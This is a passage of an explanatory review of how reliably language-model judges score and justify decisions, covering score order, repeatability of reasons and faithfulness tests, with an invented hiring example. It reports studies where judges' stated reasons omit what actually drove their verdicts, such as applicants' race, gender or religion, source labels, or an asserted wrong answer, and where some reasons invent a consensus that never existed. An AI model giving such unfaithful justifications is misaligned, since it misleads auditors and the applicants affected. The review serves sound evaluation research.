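Reusing a rubric written by the judge worked better. The model wrote one rubric for each question, and the researchers pasted it into every comparison for that question. This reduced the rate of mismatched verdicts on the hard set by 16%. It fixes part of $r$ in the formula, so the standard can't change from one pair to the next. An employer could do the same by agreeing on one rubric for the post instead of having the judge generate new criteria for each applicant.

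Older, weaker evidence suggests that asking for an explanation makes accuracy less sensitive to changes of model version. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether political statements were true and allowed it to answer only with a number. Accuracy was 66.5% with one version of the model and 56.0% with the version released three months later. Prompts that asked for an explanation seemed less affected by the change, but the number-only prompt may just have suited the earlier version. When the researchers supplied a fact-checking article with its conclusion removed, the later version did better than the earlier one.

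### Why the results differ

These studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues measured consistency, while Kraisingkorn and colleagues measured whether predictions matched what customers did. An explanation that always leaves out the most useful fact could improve consistency but reduce accuracy. The tasks also differ. A judge comparing two answers to a mathematics problem can find an error by working through the steps, but a few sentences in a shopper's voice add no information about a coupon that wasn't already in the purchase history.

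Training is the third difference. Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, fine-tuned a small model to mark school essays on traits such as organisation and word choice and to write a one-sentence rationale for each mark. They measured agreement with human markers using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Average agreement across the traits was 0.711 when the model gave the score first and 0.682 when it wrote the rationale first, and agreement was higher with the score first on all 11 traits.

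The way the training data was made could explain this. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the rationales after being given the human marker's score, so the small model learned to explain marks that were already set. It can do that when the score comes first, but when the rationale comes first, it has to write as though a mark were already set. If it starts with criticisms that suit a 2, it will probably give a 2.

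Training on rationales improved the small model's scoring. The same model trained on scores alone reached only 0.664. The final system wrote its rationales after the scores, so the gain must have come from what the model learned in training. This gain was larger than the effect of the order in which the model wrote the score and rationale, but both were small compared with the benefit of fine-tuning itself. The larger model reached 0.401 when it scored the essays without knowing the human marks.

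The invented employer uses an ordinary commercial model that has not been fine-tuned on applications and scores one applicant at a time. None of these experiments closely matches this setup. The results for the untuned Qwen model suggest a small effect on ranking, but the housing results suggest that many individual answers would still change.

### Reasoning before a score-first answer

Asking for the score first doesn't guarantee that the judge writes it first, because many current models write hidden reasoning before the visible reply. The score then depends on that reasoning, as the formula describes, whether or not the visible justification agrees with that reasoning.

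Kraisingkorn and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, whose reasoning is hidden, so they could control only whether it gave its score before or after its visible prose. AUC was 0.824 with the score first and 0.810 with the prose first, a difference of 1.4 points (interval 0.6 to 2.2). A small difference would be expected if the model did most of its reasoning before writing anything visible. But the untuned Qwen model also showed small differences, so hidden reasoning may not be the explanation.

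Two of the judges Feng and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models. Telling them to give only the verdict probably removed their visible explanation but not their hidden reasoning. Gemini's rate of mismatched verdicts changed by about one percentage point or less on both sets. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 11.5% to 14.2% on the easy set, so the visible explanation may still have mattered for that model.

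Longer hidden reasoning may also improve consistency. When Feng and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, its verdicts became somewhat more consistent. An operator who wants the model to give a score before any reasoning has to switch reasoning off in the provider's settings, if the provider allows it, because rearranging the template doesn't stop the hidden reasoning.

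### Earlier scores in the same reply

Reasoning isn't the only text that can influence a score. If the employer's form asks for separate scores for experience, communication and software skills, the judge writes the second score after the first and the third after both. For two scores,

$$P(s_1,s_2\mid x)=P(s_1\mid x)\,P(s_2\mid x,s_1)$$

Suppose the judge gives an applicant a 4 for experience in half of its runs and a 2 in the other half. It then gives a 4 for communication with probability 0.7 if the first score was a 4, but only 0.4 if it was a 2. The applicant's letter is the same in every run, so a chance difference in the first score has changed the probability of a good second score. This effect is called anchoring, where later numbers shift towards an earlier one.

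Anchoring is hard to detect by comparing applicants, because people with good experience may also communicate well. Running the judge repeatedly on the same application is more informative. The applicant's abilities are the same in every run, so if the experience and communication scores rise and fall together, something in the judge's output must be connecting them. It could be the first score itself or a remark in the reasoning that affected both.

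The best evidence so far is indirect, because the effect that Xu and colleagues found when they rotated the criteria could come from the earlier scores or from the changed order of the instructions.

The housing survey has the same limitation. Each model answered questions about a development an eighth of a mile away and one two miles away, in random order. Cai and colleagues measured how much more the nearer site reduced support among homeowners than among renters. For Qwen 2.5 14B, this difference averaged −0.242 points, but it shifted by 0.367 with the order, from about −0.06 with the nearer site first to −0.43 with the farther site first. Someone who saw only one order could conclude that owners and renters react almost alike or very differently, depending on which order it was. The corresponding shift among human respondents was 0.036, with an interval that easily includes zero. Cai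 and colleagues did not directly test whether the model was more sensitive to order than people are.

Earlier scores can also help the model give later ones. Do and colleagues compare an existing essay scorer that writes all its trait scores in one sequence with a version that uses a separate model for each trait. The single-sequence scorer agreed slightly better with human markers, at 0.700 against 0.683, presumably because an essay's organisation helps predict its score for content.

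The advantage disappeared when explanations came between the scores. In a trial on one part of the data, Do and colleagues had their own model write every score and rationale in a single pass, and agreement fell to 0.454. They suggest that the long text made later scores unstable and that information about the essay got lost. Their model has fewer than a billion parameters, so a large commercial model may do much better. Still, an employer that adds a written reason for each of seven criteria changes the text that precedes the judge's seventh score.

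### Probabilities that look certain after reasoning

Reasoning often makes the judge look more certain than it is. Kraisingkorn and colleagues found a more extreme version of the narrowing that Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-4o's probabilities. When a model trained to reason before answering wrote its reasoning about each grocery customer, its probability of then answering "YES" was below 2% or above 98% for 87% of customers. When the same model answered immediately, its probabilities were spread smoothly over the range.

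Even when the narrowing occurs, the judge may give a different verdict on another run, because a probability read after one reasoning text, $P(s\mid x,r)$, applies only to that text. For example, a judge might write a favourable text about an applicant in 66% of runs and then always invite them, and write an unfavourable one in the other 34% and then always reject them. After the reasoning, the probability of the verdict would be 1 in every run, even though the verdict varies between runs.

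If $S$ is 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection, the total variation splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\mathbb{E}_r[\operatorname{Var}(S\mid r)]+\operatorname{Var}_r(\mathbb{E}[S\mid r])$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains once the text is written, and the second is the variation between texts. For the original applicant, who has a 0.66 chance of an interview, the two parts are about 0.138 and 0.086, which add up to 0.224. For the judge that always looks certain, the total is also 0.224, but all of it comes from variation between texts, so token probabilities after a single text would show none of it.

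Putting the reasons before the score did not consistently reduce the spread of scores in Chen and colleagues' dialogue experiment either. The standard deviation rose from 1.11 to 1.22 for the earlier version of GPT-4 and fell from 1.06 to 0.95 for the later one.

Extreme probabilities were also a poor sign of how much the reasoning had harmed the ranking. On the US grocery data, the untuned Qwen model had the largest share of extreme probabilities, 68%, but lost only 3.9 points of AUC, while the version trained to reason first lost 9.3.

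The probability-weighted mean can help when the judge writes the score immediately, but it adds little after a page of reasoning, because the uncertainty is then in which reasoning the judge happened to write. An operator can see that uncertainty by running the whole prompt several times at a temperature above 0 and looking at how the scores vary. Kraisingkorn and colleagues could get neither token probabilities nor control over temperature from GPT-5.5. With a model like that, repeated runs at the provider's own settings are the only option.

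## How justifications vary when the verdict does not

An applicant for the invented logistics post might have several weaknesses that would each justify a rejection. Suppose the judge rejects this applicant in every run but names only one weakness each time. It cites limited experience with inventory software in 50% of runs, a lack of supervisory experience in 30% and short stays in previous jobs in 20%. The verdict is perfectly repeatable, yet two runs give the same reason with a probability of only

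$$0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38$$

A yes/no verdict has only two possible values, but the judge can justify it in many ways. Its reasons can vary widely without changing the verdict, as long as they all lead to the same one.

Some rubrics give the same score for different findings. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* explains that under the Thai bar exam's marking rules, a 1 can mean either a wrong answer with partly acceptable reasoning or a right answer with unusable reasoning. Two examiners who both give a 1 may therefore disagree about whether the answer was right. The judges in that study had to report the category as well as the score, so these disagreements are visible.

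### The Stability Trap

Shergadwala measured how often language models repeat their reasons when they judge the output of two personnel applications. One application turns feedback about an employee into a performance review. The other writes a "career vision statement" from a worker's history and goals. A language model generated 50 fictional people for the first application and 30 for the second. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small version of DeepSeek R1) then wrote a text for each person, which produced 320 outputs. The same models judged all the outputs, including their own, 90 times each at temperature 0.

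In each run, the judge answered 15 yes/no questions about the output and wrote a brief justification before each answer. Eight questions had a checkable answer, such as whether a review kept to 200 words. The other seven were matters of opinion, such as whether the review's tone was constructive.

To decide whether two justifications gave the same reason, Shergadwala first had a program extract the core of each one. For a word count it took the number, for a check on required content it took the quoted words, and for most other questions it took the whole sentence without punctuation and common words. A small language model turned each extract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program grouped extracts whose lists were almost identical. If $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest group and $N$ the number of runs, the repeatability of the justification is

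$$R=\frac{n_{\max}}{N}\times 100$$

Verdict agreement averaged more than 99% for both applications and both kinds of question. The justifications were far less uniform, as these examples show:

| What the judge checked | Same verdict | Commonest justification |
|---|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | 99.6% | 19.4% |
| Vision statement has at most 500 words | >99.9% | 29.8% |
| Review includes two of the listed project examples | 100% | 95.9% |
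| Vision statement includes two of the listed skills | 100% | 92.3% |
| Vision statement includes the worker's stated goal | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Vision statement feels "action-oriented" | 100% | 35.2% |
| Review avoids absolute terms such as "always" | 100% | 46.5% |
| Headline is a punchy, memorable slogan | >99.9% | 83.3% |

For the 200-word limit, the most common word count appeared in only about 17 of the 90 runs. The verdict stayed the same because 185 and 192 are both under 200. The verdict on a 198-word review would be less stable, since a small error could put the count over the limit.

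Models process tokens rather than words, so a judge that doesn't count step by step has to estimate the word count. It probably gives many numbers similar probabilities, so the number it writes can change between runs even at temperature 0. The judge can copy a listed skill or project example from the prompt.

### Which variation matters

A text has only one correct word count, apart from small disputes over things like hyphens. The correct count can't appear more often than the most common one, so at most 19.4% of the justifications for the 200-word limit can have stated it. At least four in five must have given a wrong number or no exact number. Shergadwala doesn't compare the counts with the true lengths, but this follows from the repeatability figure alone. Even if all the verdicts are right, an auditor who reads "the text contains 185 words" as a measurement will usually be relying on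 a wrong number.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) compares models' word counts with the true counts. Seven models from different companies read management's answers from 1,946 calls with financial analysts. One task was to count specific items, such as names and dates, and divide by the total number of words. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. These texts averaged 3,900 words, so the errors on a 200-word review may be smaller.

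For the "action-oriented" criterion, however, repeatability can be low even when every justification is true. A judge may cite the verb "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both can be in the text and support a "Yes". If a statement had five equally good examples and the judge picked one at random in each run, the most common example would appear in little more than 20% of runs. A careful human reader who judged the same text twice might also choose different examples.

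High repeatability isn't always a good sign. Shergadwala reports that justifications for the slogan criterion converged on broad assertions. A judge that always writes that the headline is punchy and memorable scores well on repeatability, even though its justification only restates the question.

The measure may also count a reworded reason as a new one. Shergadwala set the clustering threshold strictly enough to separate "155" from "156", then used the same threshold for sentences. He does not report having human readers check the resulting groups. For example, when a review passes the criterion about absolute terms, the model has no offending word to cite, so much of the variation probably comes from different ways of saying that the review contains no such words.

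*EVADE* (2025) supports this suspicion. It compared explanations for the same label in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Most models' explanations differed more in vocabulary than human explanations did, but were closer to each other in meaning. The low figures for matters of opinion in Shergadwala's study are therefore weak evidence that the judges' reasons changed. The word-count figures don't have this weakness, because a count of 185 and a count of 192 are different claims however they are worded.

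The share of the most common justification also depends on the number of runs. With five runs it can't be lower than 20%, because even if all five justifications differ, each makes up a fifth of the total. For the 200-word limit, the share fell from 33.4% with five runs to 19.4% with 90. The probability that two runs give the same justification, such as the 0.38 for the invented applicant, doesn't depend on the number of runs in this way, so it would be easier to compare between studies.

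Nine of Shergadwala's 14 style criteria scored below 60%, although he concludes that judges give stable reasons on matters of style. His results better support a distinction between evidence that the judge can copy and evidence that it has to estimate or select. His advice to leave word counts to ordinary code also follows from these results. The models he tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may count more accurately, especially if they reason at length first.

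### Other repeated and parallel runs

Two smaller studies also found that reasons vary more than short answers do. In *CLEV* (2025), a GPT model judged 100 answers to factual questions five times each. Its true/false verdict on each answer was the same all five times, but its explanations often cited different supporting facts. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or whether the cited facts were correct.

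In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity of its answers averaged 0.921 for factual questions, such as the publication reference, 0.750 for descriptions of the data and 0.551 for questions that required a justification. A publication reference and a word count each have one right answer, but the model can find the reference in the text. Justifications are also longer and can be worded in more ways, so differences in wording may again explain part of the gap.

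Different models can agree on scores and still explain them differently. When Boustanifar and Mansouri had their seven models rate how positive each call was, the rankings correlated at 0.85 on average, while the similarity of the justifications averaged 0.69. They regard 0.69 as low, but they don't report how similar one model's justifications are when it repeats the same task, so there is little to compare it with.

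They also found the opposite pattern, in which models cite the same evidence but give different scores. In one call, the retailer Best Buy discussed the effect of import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave the company a political-risk score of 0.75. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but gave a score of 0 because it did not classify them as a political risk. An auditor who checked only whether the cited passage existed would have accepted both scores.

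### Do justifications survive rewording?

All of these studies kept the prompt fixed. Rewording could change the reasons without affecting the verdict, and a test that looks only at verdicts would miss it. Suppose a new template leads the employer's judge to cite inventory software in 20% of runs, supervision in 50% and short stays in 30%. The judge still rejects the applicant every time. Two runs with the same template give the same reason with probability 0.38 under either wording, but one run from each template does so with probability

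$$0.5(0.2)+0.3(0.5)+0.2(0.3)=0.31$$

The commonest reason has changed, at a cost of seven percentage points in agreement.

Few studies have used real paraphrases to test whether justifications change when the verdict does not. Bellibatlu and colleagues compare only verdicts. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) comes closer. It used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks by whether AI could affect them, then tried three rewordings of the prompt on 1,000 tasks. Between 84.3% and 88.7% of the yes/no labels stayed the same. The original labels came with written rationales, but the reported rewording results cover only the labels.

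The closest evidence on justifications comes from prompts that differ in design as well as wording. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three models decide whether two database records described the same item, such as a camera. Each model also scored how much each field, such as the camera's model name, had contributed to its yes/no answer. One prompt asked for this directly, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third added ten worked examples with explanations.

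The researchers ranked the fields by their stated importance and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of field pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0 means that half the pairs are in the same order, as expected by chance. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. For ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6, so two prompts put roughly 80% of the pairs in the same order.

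These models ran at temperature 0, and the study's summary measures varied by less than 5% over five repeats, so chance probably explains only part of the disagreement. But the worked examples showed the models how to assign importance, which a paraphrase would not do. Teofili and colleagues also don't separate out the cases where the yes/no answer stayed the same. Their results make it plausible that a paraphrase would change the stated reasons, but we can't tell from them by how much.

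Prompt design can also affect whether a justification supports its verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) compared a prompt that asked for a verdict and an explanation with a longer one that also asked for a repair. GPT-4o checked whether each explanation agreed with its verdict. On one set of programming problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's explanations were about 50% more likely to contradict the verdict, or be too vague to support it, with the longer prompt. The added repair task is a likely cause, so this isn't evidence about paraphrasing either.

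### Two rejections of the same applicant

The invented employer's log normally has one justification per applicant. Suppose the compliance officer runs one rejected application through the judge again with the same template. The first justification cites limited experience with inventory software, and the second cites a lack of supervisory experience. The officer reads the application and finds both true.

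If the rubric asks for both software and supervisory experience, the two justifications are compatible, but each is incomplete. The omissions may be harmless for the policy check, but they matter to an applicant who receives only the first justification, takes a software course and is then rejected for lack of supervisory experience.

If the post involves no supervision and the rubric doesn't mention it, the second justification breaks the employer's rule that only job-related criteria may count. In the example at the start, the judge cites supervision in 30% of runs. An officer who reads one justification therefore has a 70% chance of missing the problem, even though the application and the template are the same in every run.

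The justifications from the two runs might also contradict each other. If the applicant has two years of warehouse work in one and six in the other, at least one is wrong, and the officer can check the application. If the log contained only the first justification, the officer would have no reason to doubt the figure. Even two accurate and compatible justifications could both omit the childcare gap that lowered the score.

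## Whether the justification names what drove the score

A justification is faithful if it names the factors that changed the score. The standard test changes one detail of the case, called the cue, and keeps everything else fixed. If the score changes, the cue affected it, and a faithful justification should mention the cue. Repeated runs of an identical prompt, like Shergadwala's, can't test faithfulness because no factor changes between runs.

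*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) ran an early version of this test. It reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but they justified the choice with arguments about the question and didn't mention the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* later found the same problem without a planted cue. When models were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, they sometimes answered "Yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time.

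### Testing the childcare gap

The invented employer's compliance officer can run this test on the applicant with the two-year gap for childcare. The officer makes a second copy of the application that closes the gap without changing the length of any job. Scoring a case again with one detail changed is called a counterfactual rerun. The officer has the judge score each copy 20 times, because a single changed score could be chance.

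Suppose the judge gives a 4 or better in 6 runs with the gap and in 15 runs without it. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so the gap probably matters. The officer then reads the 14 justifications for rejecting the original application. If all of them cite limited experience with inventory software and none mentions the gap, they leave out something that probably affected the decision.

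Both copies describe the same limited experience with software, so that can't explain why the judge treats them differently. For the copy without the gap, the judge might write that ten years in warehousing make up for the limited software experience.

The test covers only the detail that the officer changed. The applicant's address might also affect the judge's score, but nobody will know until someone tests that too. Changing exactly one detail is also hard. For example, closing the gap makes the applicant's career start two years later, which might suggest a younger person.

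The test measures how far the cue moves decisions and how often the justifications mention the cue when it does. The second measure should cover only cases where the cue changed the verdict, because an accurate justification need not mention a cue that made no difference.

### Labels for source and date

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran the test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At temperature 0, each model chose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to Reddit questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt gave each text an invented source or date, for example "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)." The researchers then swapped the two labels and ran the same pairs again.

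These are the shifts towards the first-named label, in percentage points:

| Labels | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert over unknown source | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
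| Justifications that mention the label | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper defines the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but the published figures are net changes, calculated as the difference between two selection rates. GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and in 42 when it was labeled 1950, so at least 30 verdicts changed.

The smallest shifts could be due to chance. If the labels had no effect, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way. If a shift of 4 points came from just four changed verdicts, all in the same direction, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be $2\times(1/2)^4$, or 12.5%. The shifts of 22 and 30 points are too large to be due to chance.

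None of roughly 3,400 justifications gave a label as a reason. Most of the verdicts would probably have been the same with the labels swapped, so there was no effect to mention. But the labels did change some verdicts, and the justifications for those didn't give a label as a reason either.

However, the prompt made the justifications less likely to mention the date. It asked for the verdict first and then for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". A date doesn't fit that question well, because being written in 2025 doesn't in itself make a text clearer or more correct. Asking what had influenced the choice might have produced some mentions of the date. The employer's template has the same weakness, since asking for a reason invites remarks about the applicant's merits.

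It may sometimes be legitimate to consider an answer's date. An answer about medicine from 1950 is probably out of date, and a careful human judge might mark it down. But if the date changed the verdict, a justification that leaves it out is unfaithful, whether or not the date should have mattered.

### Reasons for abandoning a correct answer

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) added a cue after the model had answered, whereas Marioriyad and colleagues presented theirs with the texts that the judges compared. Hu and Qu asked six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, then showed them six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. Some prompts attributed the lines to numbered people or to a panel of expert professors, while others just repeated "The answer is B" without attributing it to anyone.

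When they were merely asked to double-check, the models abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers. With the six unattributed lines, they abandoned 66.5%, so the assertion clearly caused most of the changes. In a supporting test, the researchers asked the models to justify their new answers, and GPT-4o-mini sorted 3,578 of these justifications into categories:

| Source of the wrong answer | Correct answers abandoned | Reasons about the question itself | References to people or a consensus | Mentions of reconsidering |
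|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 66.5% | 95.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 86.3% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Panel of experts | 79.4% | 76.4% | 22.5% | 0.6% |

The 2.9% in the first row are justifications that appealed to other people or to general agreement, although the prompt had mentioned neither. They are worse than incomplete justifications, because someone checking the decision would look for a consensus that never existed.

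Hu and Qu also count the references in the other two rows as invented. But those prompts contained answers attributed to people or experts, so some of the references may be accurate. Even if all of them are accurate, more than three-quarters of the justifications in the expert condition don't mention the panel.

The models were small and gave each justification in response to a separate request after answering. A person who re-coded 60 justifications agreed fairly well with GPT-4o-mini's coding (Cohen's kappa of 0.65). Hu and Qu call this part of their study exploratory. Even so, classification errors can't easily explain the very high share of reasons about the question itself.

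The models' confidence gave no warning either. On average, they assigned a probability of 0.92 to the wrong answers they had switched to.

### When the verdict stays the same

A cue can also change the justification without changing the verdict. If the employer's judge rejects an applicant with or without the gap, but cites software in one case and "commitment" in the other, the gap has changed the reasons the applicant receives.

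*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) looked for this effect in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of summaries under five conditions. In the first, the summaries had no labels. In the second, labels identified one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarising program. The third swapped these labels, and the fourth replaced them with official-looking badges that contained no information. In the fifth, each model decided with the swapped labels, then saw the original ones and could revise its decision.

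In most of the experiments, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so one of the "true" labels was false. The experiments used paraphrases so that the summaries would be about equally good and any strong preference would have to come from something other than quality. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations changed substantially even when the verdict did not. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and then calculated the distance between the explanations with and without labels as

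$$\delta=\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists. Identical explanations have a distance of 0. The reported averages are between 0.75 and 0.81.

These values are implausible under the formula. Solving for the cosine gives $\cos\theta=1-2\delta$, so distances of 0.75 and 0.81 correspond to cosines of −0.50 and −0.62. Unrelated texts usually have a cosine around 0 or above, which would give a distance of at most about 0.5, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be much closer than that. If the researchers forgot to divide by two, the cosines would be 0.19 to 0.25, and the explanations would be quite different. If they accidentally reported the cosine itself, the explanations barely changed. The published figures therefore can't show how much the labels changed the explanations.

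A second measure scores an explanation 1 if its wording is closer to a description of the label that should benefit, and 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label. Mistral-7B had the highest average, about 0.43, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as strong alignment with the label. But an average below 0.5 means that more explanations were closer to the description of the other label. The 0.43 is also hard to interpret without the same measurement for explanations written with no labels.

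The verdicts provide clearer evidence of an effect, although not quite the expected one. With no labels, Mistral-7B preferred the first summary in 550 of 1,000 comparisons. With labels, it preferred the first summary in all 1,000, whether the labels were "true", swapped or meaningless badges. Adding labels greatly changed this judge's verdicts, but the content of the labels seems to have had no effect.

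### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a protocol that might make justifications more faithful. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each with a quotation. It can't change these notes afterwards. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, adds up the scores and gives a verdict with a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

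The researchers compared this protocol with a prompt that asked for a verdict and a short explanation, and another that told the judge to consider the same four criteria. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each judge revised after seeing the second set of labels. The last column shows how often the evidence-first protocol produced a tie without labels.

| Judge | Verdict and explanation | Criteria listed | Evidence first | Ties, evidence first |
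|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% | 89% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% | 90% |

Listing the criteria made almost no difference, perhaps because the printed version of that prompt still asks for the verdict before the explanation. Fixing the evidence first reduced revisions from 76–85% to 5–22%.

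Much of this improvement probably comes from ties. Without labels, the judge never declared a tie in 1,000 comparisons under the ordinary prompt, although the prompt allowed it. It always chose one summary, even when the two were nearly equal, and a new label could easily reverse that choice. Under the evidence-first protocol, the judge usually called these pairs ties, as the human annotators did. The protocol therefore produces better judgements of these summaries, but the experiment doesn't show how well it prevents labels from swaying the judge when one candidate is better.

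The protocol also did not completely remove the effect of the labels. Gemma-2-9B expressed a preference in only 77 of 1,000 comparisons with the swapped labels, but it revised 22% of its verdicts when it saw the other labels. If the 22% is of all 1,000 comparisons, at least 143 revisions changed a tie to a preference.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. With the ordinary prompt, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B preferred the first summary every time under either set of labels, so it is strange that switching labels changed 76% and 82% of their verdicts, respectively. Some verdicts may have changed because the judge was asked again. The study doesn't control for this by having the judge decide a second time without new labels, as Hu and Qu's experiment did with its request to double-check. It also reports no confidence intervals.

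For the employer, an evidence-first protocol would at least leave quotations that the officer could compare with the application. It would not guarantee that the notes are faithful, because the judge has access to the whole case while writing them. A judge influenced by the childcare gap could quote the applicant's weakest sentences and then score those quotations consistently.

### Race, gender and religion in hiring and lending

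Invented labels are easy to control, but employers and lenders worry more about traits such as race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

In simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. A difference in either direction would break the invented employer's rule that only job-related criteria may count.

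The researchers searched the models' reasoning for references to race and gender, both by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where Black applicants and women had interview rates 10 to 11 points higher. Changing the name changed the decision on 63 CVs, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. With 63 cases, the true rate of mentions could still be as high as about 5%.

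Karvonen and Marks also have evidence from inside four open models that race and gender caused the differences. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. For race, they averaged the activations for texts about Black and White applicants and used the difference between the two averages to find a direction $u$ of length 1. They then changed each activation $v$ to

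$$v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the activation's position along that direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, every activation has the same position along $u$, so the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish the groups. They did the same for gender. The differences in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The method also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, which suggests that the models had inferred the applicant's race from the college.

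Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such traits. A language model reads a few applications and suggests traits that might matter. It then describes how to add or remove each trait, and the pipeline produces two versions of every application. The model under test reasons about each version and makes a yes/no decision. If $n_+$ applications succeed only with the trait and $n_-$ only without it, the effect among $n$ applications is

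$$\Delta=\frac{n_+-n_-}{n}$$

Random changes should be equally common in both directions, so the researchers test whether $n_+$ and $n_-$ differ by more than chance would explain, correcting for the number of traits tested. They call the trait "unverbalized" if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. This definition allows some mentions, so it is weaker than the complete silence Karvonen and Marks found.

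Seven models made decisions on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. These are some of the traits that raised acceptance rates without usually appearing in the reasoning:

| Decision | Favoured trait | Models affected | Effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Female | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Job interview | Black, mostly suggested by name | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
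| Loan | Female | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loan | Minority race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loan | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loan | Proficient English or formal tone | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| University place | Female | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| University place | Minority race or ethnicity | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The result for religion comes from Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair of loan applications, only a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation differed. Claude rejected one application, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debt. Neither justification gave religion as a factor, and religion was given as a factor in only 12.4% of all the pairs in which the decision changed. The debt was a real weakness in both applications, so it couldn't explain the difference, just as the inventory software couldn't in the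 childcare example.

The method performed well in tests where the researchers knew the right answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalise a trait without mentioning it, and the method detected 34 of 40 such cases. It also correctly excluded all 40 cases in which the instructions told the model to state the preference openly.

Individual results still call for caution. A language model wrote the altered applications and may have changed more than the intended trait, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate traits. Arcuschin and colleagues report that only 67% of the effects have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. That is surprising for effects that passed a stricter significance test, unless the intervals were calculated without accounting for the pairing of the applications. The consistent direction of the effects is more persuasive than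 any single figure, because every gender effect favoured women and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group.

Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no demographic gap in hiring decisions by newer models. Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no gap until they added details about the company to the prompt, so finding no gap with one prompt doesn't rule out a gap with another. The two studies' results may differ because of the models, the prompts or both.

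### A model that mentions demographics

Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception in Arcuschin and colleagues' study. Its reasoning mentioned one race-related trait in 67.5% of the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. For instance, Grok wrote that an applicant was probably from an underrepresented minority, judging by her name. In university admissions, it sometimes counted minority status in an applicant's favour because it "adds diversity value".

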